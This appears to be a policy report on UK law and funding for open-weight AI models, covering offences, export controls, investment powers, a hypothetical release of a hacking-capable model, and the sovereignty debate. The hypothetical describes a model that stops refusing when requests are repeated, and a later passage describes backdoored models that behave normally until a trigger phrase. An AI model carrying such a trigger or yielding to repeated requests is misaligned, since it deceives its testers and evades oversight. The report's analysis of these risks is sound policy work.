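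The offence covers only models "made or adapted" to produce illegal images. A general-purpose image model can often produce them, but its developer did not make it for that purpose, so publishing it is not normally an offence. Someone who fine-tunes the same model on abuse images has adapted it, and commits an offence by doing so, by keeping the result or by uploading it. The law therefore applies to the altered copies that have caused most of the harm, but not normally to the original release.

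This offence is well targeted because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own such a tool. Banning possession is harder to extend to other dangers. A model adapted to find flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so a law against possessing it would also apply to the security industry.

The offence was also less of a problem for developers than existing law. A developer who wants to know whether an image model can produce illegal images has to try to make some, and making them is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 ministers proposed a testing defence, under which they could authorise AI developers and child protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation to carry out these tests. The defence allows testing but does not require it. Testing an open-weight model is most useful before publication, when the developer can still remove images from the training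 data or decide to keep the weights private.

Ministers followed the same approach for "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. They announced a ban in December 2025. On 12 January 2026, during an outcry over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, Kendall told the Commons that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to supply tools designed for creating intimate images without consent. The government then added the offence to the bill in the Lords. The offence depends more on a tool's purpose than on its abilities, so a general-purpose model that can make such images is much less likely to be covered.

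The bill became law in the spring of 2026, but many of its provisions take effect only on dates that ministers set by regulation. A prosecutor therefore has to check whether each offence was in force on the day of the alleged conduct.

### Weights under the Computer Misuse Act

An older offence, aimed at hacking tools, could in theory cover a general-purpose model. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, prohibits making or supplying an "article" with the intention that someone use it to commit a computer crime, and supplying one in the belief that it is likely to be used that way. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so model weights almost certainly count. The maximum sentence is two years.

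Developers rarely intend their models to be used for crime, so the second version is the greater concern. If a company publishes a capable model and a million people download it, some of them will very probably try to use it for hacking. On a literal reading, the company might then believe its model is likely to be used in a crime.

The same reading would make criminals of people who publish ordinary security tools, and prosecutors' guidance avoids it. Under the guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the article was developed mainly for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely it is used for lawful purposes. These factors weigh against prosecuting someone for releasing a general-purpose model, but towards prosecuting someone who fine-tunes a version to break into networks and advertises it on a criminal forum.

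The second of these suppliers therefore faces a real risk of prosecution under Section 3A, and the first only a remote one. The section also punishes people only after an upload, since nobody needs police permission to make one.

### Controls on transfer abroad

Exporters of military goods, and of civilian goods with military uses, need a government licence. The controls also cover software and technology sent electronically, so uploading a file can count as an export. But the British lists contain no general entry for AI model weights. They do cover software specially designed to deliver or control intrusion tools, but a general-purpose model isn't specially designed for that, even if it can do it well.

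Ministers can also require a licence for an item that is not on the lists by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. This power suits a shipment to a known buyer but is awkward to apply to a public download, where the exporter cannot name the recipients and most of them are harmless.

Ministers could add model weights to the export control lists by order, without a new Act. But section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 stops them from using an order to restrict "the making of information generally available to the public" unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it needs to. Parliament wanted to protect academics, but a developer publishing weights could also rely on it. The government would have to show that the particular model was dangerous enough to justify the restriction, and an order covering all large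 models would probably fail.

The United States went further than Britain in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. Officials had some reason for the exemption, since licensing each foreign recipient makes no sense once anyone can download the file, but it meant the rule did not cover the models that are hardest to control.

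The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that threaten national security. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain company takeovers. Ministers can also intervene when someone acquires an asset such as software or an algorithm, including through a licence to use it. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

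That case shows that the government can block a transfer of technology to one foreign user, whereas open release transfers it to all of them at once. A government lawyer could argue that everyone who downloads the weights under a licence acquires a right to use an asset, so ministers may intervene before release. The wording of the Act leaves some room for this argument, but Parliament wrote it for deals with identifiable buyers, and ministers do not seem to have tried using it against a publication. If they did, a court might well decide that they were using an investment law to require government permission to publish.

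### A dangerous model from a British firm

Suppose a firm in Leeds has trained a general-purpose model with private money and plans to publish the weights in a week. The firm gives the AI Security Institute early access. The model completes "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company, in seven of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. It also stops refusing requests when testers repeat them. The institute tells the firm and ministers that no other open-weight model it has tested is as good at hacking, but the firm says it will still publish the weights.

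| Who might act | Power | Could they stop the upload? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | None | No |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Advice and help after attacks | No |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition and consumer law | No, hacking ability is not a breach of either |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | Only if the model misuses personal data |
| Police and prosecutors | Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Unlikely, though they could investigate afterwards |
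| Export control officials | Export licensing | Not under the present lists, unless ministers add the model or invoke a military use |
| Ministers | National Security and Investment Act | Perhaps, on an untested reading |
| Ministers | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Perhaps, in an emergency |
| European Commission | EU AI Act | It could restrict the model's release in the EU |

The test result changes the firm's position under section 3A more than anyone else's. Before the test, its directors could honestly say they didn't think the model was much use to criminals. Now they have a letter from the government's experts showing what the model can do. But the offence depends on what the directors believe people are likely to do with it, so a prosecution would still be difficult if the firm expects almost all its users to be businesses writing software. The threat of prosecution might make the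 firm's lawyers nervous and win a few weeks' delay.

Ministers with a week to act would probably look first at the National Security and Investment Act, which lets them make an interim order while they assess a case. The firm could challenge the order in court, but ministers might gain time even if they eventually lost, and a judge might hesitate to allow an irreversible upload before hearing the full argument. An export order would have a firmer legal basis for covering this type of activity, since it could name a category of software, but officials would have to draft it quickly and show that it was no wider than necessary.

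The Civil Contingencies Act allows emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities. Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred or is about to occur, that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Governments chose not to use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Act is poorly suited to a model that might help somebody attack hospitals next month, unless there is evidence of a particular attack.

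The EU may have a clearer power than the UK to restrict a model's release. If a firm offers its model in the EU and used enough computing power to train it, the AI Act classes the model as having "systemic risk", and releasing it for free doesn't exempt it from the main duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of such a model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A firm that ignored the Commission could lose customers and pay a large fine. The power would be most useful before the weights are uploaded, because Europeans who had already downloaded them would keep them.

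If none of this works, the government has to persuade the firm. Narayan could ask the firm to offer the model behind an API for six months, or to give the weights only to vetted researchers. If the firm had signed the Seoul commitments, he could ask whether the release broke its own threshold. He could also publish the institute's findings, which might worry the firm's investors and customers. Hugging Face, as a private company that can choose what it distributes, could refuse to host the file, but this would only inconvenience the firm, which would need another way to share its weights.

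The institute could meanwhile tell companies which weaknesses the model exploits, so they can fix them before the upload. This is probably the most valuable use of the week, since the fixes would also help protect against other models.

After a model is released, victims of an attack could try to sue the firm that released it. Mishcon de Reya points out that no precedent settles whether it is negligent to release a powerful open-weight model that later enables a large attack. The institute's letter would help a claimant show that the firm could foresee the danger. The claimant would still have to establish that the firm owed them a duty of care even though a stranger committed the crime, and that the model made a difference to the attack. A small firm might also be unable to pay damages.

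Most of the rows in the table would be irrelevant to a developer in Hangzhou with no British business. The institute would probably not test the developer's model until after downloading it.

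## Growth, sovereignty and government use of open models

While ministers delayed a law on powerful AI models, they put more effort into making Britain richer through AI and less dependent on foreign companies. Open-weight models could help with both aims, because British businesses and government departments can use them without a foreign developer's continuing permission. Official plans barely mentioned these models in January 2025, but by June 2026 the AI minister was promising to make Britain a home for open-source developers, though he committed very little money to this.

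### Three recommendations out of fifty

After Labour took office in July 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford how the country could benefit from AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published Clifford's answer, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025. The report was independent, so its 50 recommendations became policy only where the government accepted them.

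Three of the recommendations mention open source, and all three are about software for the public sector. Clifford wanted departments to:

- support open-source solutions that other organisations could adopt, where appropriate
- open-source the code of their large AI systems where possible
- publish open-source solutions, guidance and case studies on one website, the AI Knowledge Hub

He did not discuss open-weight models or say whether departments should prefer them, whether Britain should try to build one, or whether a company that takes public money should publish its weights. This is a little odd, because he wanted public computing centres to buy chips from several makers to avoid "vendor lock-in", but gave no similar warning about relying on one developer's model. The closest he came was to suggest that government contracts should make suppliers regularly consider newer technology.

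Clifford mainly proposed to reduce dependence by creating British companies at the frontier. A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would invest in these companies and help them with computing, data and recruitment. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies governed their AI. A British developer of closed models would fully meet this aim, and might suit the unit better than an open developer, since a company that gives away its weights has less to sell.

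The government accepted 47 of the recommendations in full and two in part, and answered the remaining one, on copyright, by pointing to a consultation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) promised open-source code "whenever appropriate", in line with an existing code of practice. Clifford's heading was stronger and used the word "mandating". The government also promised to expand and open-source one or two public-sector tools by that summer, but made no commitment on models.

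That week Mozilla's head of UK policy, De Coverly Veale, complained in the City AM article *Open-source is the secret sauce that will power the future of AI* that open source had been "an afterthought" in British policy generally for too long. She thought many of Clifford's recommendations would help open-source developers indirectly, but wanted support aimed at them, as in France. Her best argument was that a start-up that builds its product on a closed model can lose its business when the developer changes the terms, whereas one that builds on downloaded weights can carry on.

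She also wanted the promised AI bill to cover open models. If the law settled liability for closed models but not for open ones, cautious customers would choose closed ones. This is a good point, and it applies equally to having no bill at all. Her claim that open-source AI is transparent by definition was less convincing, because nobody can tell how a model works by reading its weights. But her complaint about the Action Plan was fair, because the plan treated open source as a way for departments to share code.

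### The turn to security in February 2025

A month later the government made two decisions that observers read as a change of direction on AI safety. First, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, Britain declined to sign a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI because the statement lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. A government spokesperson also said the text did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The United States refused to sign too.

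Computing interpreted the refusal as a hint that Britain would pursue growth without much regulation. That may be right, but the government's stated reasons suggest at least as strongly that it wanted firmer language on security. The refusal reveals little about Britain's position on open-weight models, because the statement included "open" only as one of several general virtues, and signing it would not have committed Britain to supporting the publication of weights.

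On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute has continued to study some effects on society, including political persuasion, so its research has changed less than the new name suggests.

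Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through AI assurance, which means checking that systems do what their makers claim. He also wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The letter shows that some press reports were wrong to suggest that the institute was giving up on the risks of AI in general.

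The letter also contains the clearest instruction any minister has given on testing open models. "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from," Kyle wrote, and he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, "open or closed". The letter came a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, though Kyle did not name any developer. His instruction made clear that the institute's work included Chinese open-weight models, but it gave the institute no new power.

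In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI for defence. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, so the criticism went further than the evidence. Within a year, however, another part of government was building AI tools for defence teams and planned to make them open source.

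### How support for open source became explicit

In January 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a progress report on the Action Plan, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), and said it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. The report does not mention open-source or open-weight models, although the plan's first anniversary would have been an obvious time to announce support for them.

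It does describe help for one open-weight model, though without calling it open-weight. The Sovereign AI Unit had given public computing time to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates how atoms behave in materials. Its developers have published weights for several versions. MACE is a narrow scientific tool, very different from a chatbot, but it shows that public money can reach open-weight models through programmes with no policy on openness.

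The explicit support began outside the plan, with a fellowship that brings AI experts into government through the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The American company Meta contributed $1 million to it. According to the law firm CMS's *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026), the fellows were to build software that analyses pictures and videos of roads to help councils prioritise repairs, and tools that defence and security teams could use offline. The government would own everything they made, and the systems would be open source so that departments could run, inspect and adapt them.

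The government can own a program and still publish it, because the owner chooses the licence. But it has little control over copies once it has published them, so it may well keep some of the defence tools private.

In June 2026 Narayan went further in a speech at London Tech Week. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) lists three measures:

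- an Open-Source AI Builder Fund, which provides 160,000 GPU-hours on the government's research computers, worth over £500,000 (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip)
- mentoring from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the government's in-house team of AI developers
- a board of ten UK-based developers under the age of 30, chaired by Narayan, to advise on how AI is used and developed

The fund and mentoring were for the best projects from a hackathon the department had run with Nvidia the previous weekend. One winning team had made a tool for finding London's libraries, toilets and polling stations. Another had written software to spot NHS patients lost on a waiting list and draft letters to them.

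Narayan said the best AI tools "won't be built behind closed doors by a handful of companies". He also claimed that Britain had always chosen to open up new technologies, "from the World Wide Web to AlphaFold". AlphaFold is a poor example because Google DeepMind, which published the weights of AlphaFold 2 for anyone to use, gives those of AlphaFold 3 only to academics who apply for them.

He told the audience that the board would put developers at the heart of the government's "open source AI strategy", according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. The department's announcement does not set out a strategy beyond the three measures. The board's ten members also can't speak for all the developers in Britain who contribute to open-source projects. OpenUK counts more than 38,000 of them, according to ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open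 source AI*.

### What 160,000 GPU-hours can do

The fund's size suggests that the government had small-scale work in mind. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that is part of the same public resource, has 5,448 chips and could provide all 160,000 chip-hours in about 29 hours.

The builder fund is too small to train a large model. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model of 2023 took about 1.03 million GPU-hours, more than six times the whole fund. Isambard's chips are newer and do perhaps two or three times as much work per hour, but the fund would still not have covered training for that model, which was well behind the frontier in 2023.

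The fund's real purpose is to help people use open-weight models that somebody else has trained, and it is quite generous for that. A small team can fine-tune a downloaded model with a few hundred GPU-hours, and a tool that finds public toilets doesn't need a large model.

### Open source beside the rest of the AI budget

The government spends far more on other parts of AI policy. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

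| Purpose | Announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source fellowship, paid for by Meta | By February 2026 | $1 million |
| Open-Source AI Builder Fund | June 2026 | Over £500,000 of computing |
| Help for companies adopting AI | June 2026 | Over £200 million |
| AI Hardware Plan for British chip firms, computing and skills | June 2026 | £1.1 billion |
| AI Security Institute | 2025 Spending Review | £240 million |
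| AI Security Institute, addition | October 2026 | £120 million |
| Sovereign AI Unit | By January 2026 | Up to £500 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund, addition | October 2026 | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme, addition | October 2026 | £60 million or £80 million |

The two figures in the last row come from different dates. The Treasury gave the figure as £60 million on 24 October, four days before the Budget, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade body techUK, gave it as £80 million afterwards. The higher figure is probably the final one, because Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget allocated £140 million in total to the Sovereign AI Unit, which is the sum of £60 million and £80 million.

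The extra money the Budget gave the institute is about 240 times the value of the builder fund. The comparison slightly understates support for open-source developers, who can also benefit from money not set aside for them. The MACE researchers did, and the institute's own budget pays for Inspect and for research on making open-weight models safer. Still, the amount ministers set aside specifically for open-source AI is tiny, and about half of it came from Meta.

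The larger programmes also do not favour openness. Companies that win contracts under the procurement scheme keep the intellectual property they create, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), so they decide whether to publish anything. This is sensible if the aim is to create companies that can export, but it is nearly the opposite of the fellowship, where the government owns the work and intends to share it. The Sovereign AI fund's first purchase of shares was in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*.

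In September 2026 the industry body techUK proposed a tax credit for investment in open-source AI. The consultancy Public First estimated that the credit would raise investment in open-source AI research and development from £694 million to £871 million a year. The Chancellor, John Healey, did not include it in the Budget. The estimated gain of £177 million is difficult to judge without knowing how much tax the Treasury would lose. Some of the credit would go to companies for work they would have done anyway.

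### Which models departments run

Public-sector AI tools often have open-source code but rely on a closed model. A meeting assistant, for example, consists of a program that records the discussion and lays out the minutes, and a language model that writes the summary. The government can publish the program while the model stays on a company's servers.

The progress report describes two of i.AI's tools. Minute summarises meetings, and 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using it by January 2026. Extract turns old planning documents into data. The report does not name the models these tools use. But in June 2025 the government announced that Extract used Google's Gemini, and the Guardian reported that Humphrey, the set of civil service tools that includes Minute, relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All of these models were closed. The tools may have changed models since,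 because a program that uses a model through an API can switch to another fairly easily.

A department has good reasons to choose a closed model. It can start the same day, it pays only for what it uses, and the developer runs the computers. The best closed models are also a few months ahead of the best open ones. For a council that only wants meeting minutes written, the risk that the developer will withdraw the model is not a major concern.

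The case for open weights is much stronger in the fellowship's defence work. A tool that must work offline can't call an API, so its model has to be on the user's own computer. The government could train that model itself or license one privately from a developer, but downloading an open-weight model is far cheaper. The same applies to tools that use police or hospital data that officials want to keep on site.

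### The argument from sovereignty

Sovereignty here means being able to decide how the country uses AI without another country's permission. Public First's *Capability, control and growth* gives the fullest version of the argument for open models. It argues that open-source AI gives organisations the best view of how a system works and the most control over their data and later changes to the system, and that it lets Britain build skills at home. Public First says this does not require Britain to own the technology.

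Clifford's idea of sovereignty was for Britain to have a stake in the companies that make frontier models, whereas Public First wants British users to control the models they already have. Spending on one goal does little to advance the other. For example, if Sovereign AI invested in a successful closed developer, a hospital in Hull would still be renting the model it uses.

Control is the most convincing argument for open models, because Washington can cut foreigners off from a closed model, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but not from weights already stored in Britain. In July, Amanda Brock of OpenUK wrote that the United States had "rock[ed] the world" by denying some AI to non-citizens, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*. She used the episode to urge Burnham's new government to take open source seriously. Before the Budget,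 the trade body UKAI warned that Britain risked becoming a "vassal state", according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026*.

Staff with the weights can test a model thoroughly, but they can't read the weights to find out why it behaves as it does, which weakens the argument about inspection. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it is given a particular phrase, and testers who never typed the phrase would not notice. For a department using a Chinese model, this is a greater concern than the security of its data, because a model running on a computer with no outside connection can't send anything to China.

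Open weights also leave Britain dependent on whoever publishes the next model. Britain could reduce that dependence by training its own model, but a leading one could cost several times the whole Sovereign AI budget, based on the upper estimate the Lords committee heard in 2024.

A department that switches from an American API to a Chinese model will probably still depend on American chips, and the United States restricts exports of those too. The £1.1 billion hardware plan addresses this dependence better than anything in the open-source package, although British chip firms are unlikely to replace Nvidia soon.

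HM Treasury's announcement quoted Narayan as saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which leaves room for some reliance. In the same week, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, he said that the real divide was between being passive about AI and shaping it, and he rejected leaving it either to foreign countries or to "tech barons". Both remarks fit a policy of using some foreign models and building some British ones, but he did not say in either which a department should choose.

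### The cost of running a model at home

Weights are often free to download, but departments have to pay for the computers that run them. The builder fund's figures imply a price of about £3.13 per GPU-hour. A rough estimate at that price assumes that each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and that a department keeps one copy of a model running all year. It leaves out the extra memory that a model needs while it works, so the real costs would be higher.

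| Model | Memory for the weights | Chips | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 2 | About £55,000 |
| Kimi K3, compressed to half a byte each | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | About £490,000 |
| Kimi K3, two bytes each | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | About £1.9 million |

One compressed copy of Kimi K3 would therefore use up nearly the whole builder fund in a year. The department would pay this even when nobody was using the model, and would need staff to maintain the system. An API is likely to be cheaper for a team that makes a few hundred requests a day. Self-hosting starts to make sense when thousands of officials share computers, or when a smaller model is good enough.

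The cost of sovereignty depends mostly on how capable the model has to be. The cost seems justified for emergency services, defence and a few other tasks that have to continue during a dispute with another country, but paying it for everything would be extravagant. A cheaper compromise is to use closed models for everyday work and keep a tested open-weight model ready in case access to them ends.

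### Who pays for the argument

Many of those making the sovereignty argument would benefit if the government accepted it. OpenUK represents the open technology industry and exists to promote open source. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state's main research funder, paid it to advise on digital infrastructure. OpenUK's *Making the UK the Home of Open Source*, published in March 2026, sets out proposals from that work. TechUK and UKAI call for investment that would go to the companies they represent.

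Public First does research for paying clients, so it is important to know who commissioned a report before relying on its numbers. Companies on both sides of the debate over open models use its work. Clifford's estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 came from a Public First study of Google's impact on Britain, and Google's leading models are closed.

Meta and Nvidia also have interests. When Meta paid for the fellowship, it was the best-known American publisher of open weights, and officials who learn to build on open models might later build on Meta's. Two months later, Meta released its next leading model without publishing the weights. Nvidia, which helped run the hackathon, sells the chips people need to run open models, so it gains whichever developer is ahead.

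Closed developers are offering much more. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the offer is still hundreds of times Meta's contribution. The credits will probably make the lab a heavy user of closed models. That is defensible in biology, where a model good enough to help the lab may be too dangerous to publish. But it also gives two American companies a place in a British security institution.

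None of this makes the sovereignty argument wrong, since anyone can check that a downloaded model keeps working after its developer withdraws it. The interested parties' estimates of how much money a subsidy would bring in deserve more suspicion, because they are much harder for outsiders to test.

### Open-source tools and open frontier weights

The measures Narayan announced were about applications, though his accompanying remark about closed doors sounds like a policy on frontier models. All the winning hackathon tools could be built on a closed model and still have their code published. None of the three measures includes a request for developers to publish weights or funding to train a frontier model. In October 2026 Narayan told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. This is consistent with his support for open applications, because a tool that finds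 polling stations would not help anyone plan a cyber-attack.

Government support for applications may still affect later decisions about model weights. If councils, hospitals and start-ups come to rely on downloaded models, ministers will find it harder to restrict them, and more people will complain if they try. This could be useful, since officials who use open models will better understand the drawbacks of restricting them. It could also make the government slow to act against a dangerous release if its own services depend on the developer. Ministers could limit that problem by encouraging departments to use small models, which a rule aimed at the most capable ones would not cover.

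The question would become much harder if Sovereign AI invested in a British company that trained a very capable general-purpose model. As a shareholder, the government would want the company to sell access. Its speeches about open source would be a reason to publish the weights, but the AI Security Institute might advise against publication after testing the model's hacking abilities. The fund's new focus on robotics and manufacturing makes this case less likely in the near future, but ministers have not said which of the three considerations would take priority.
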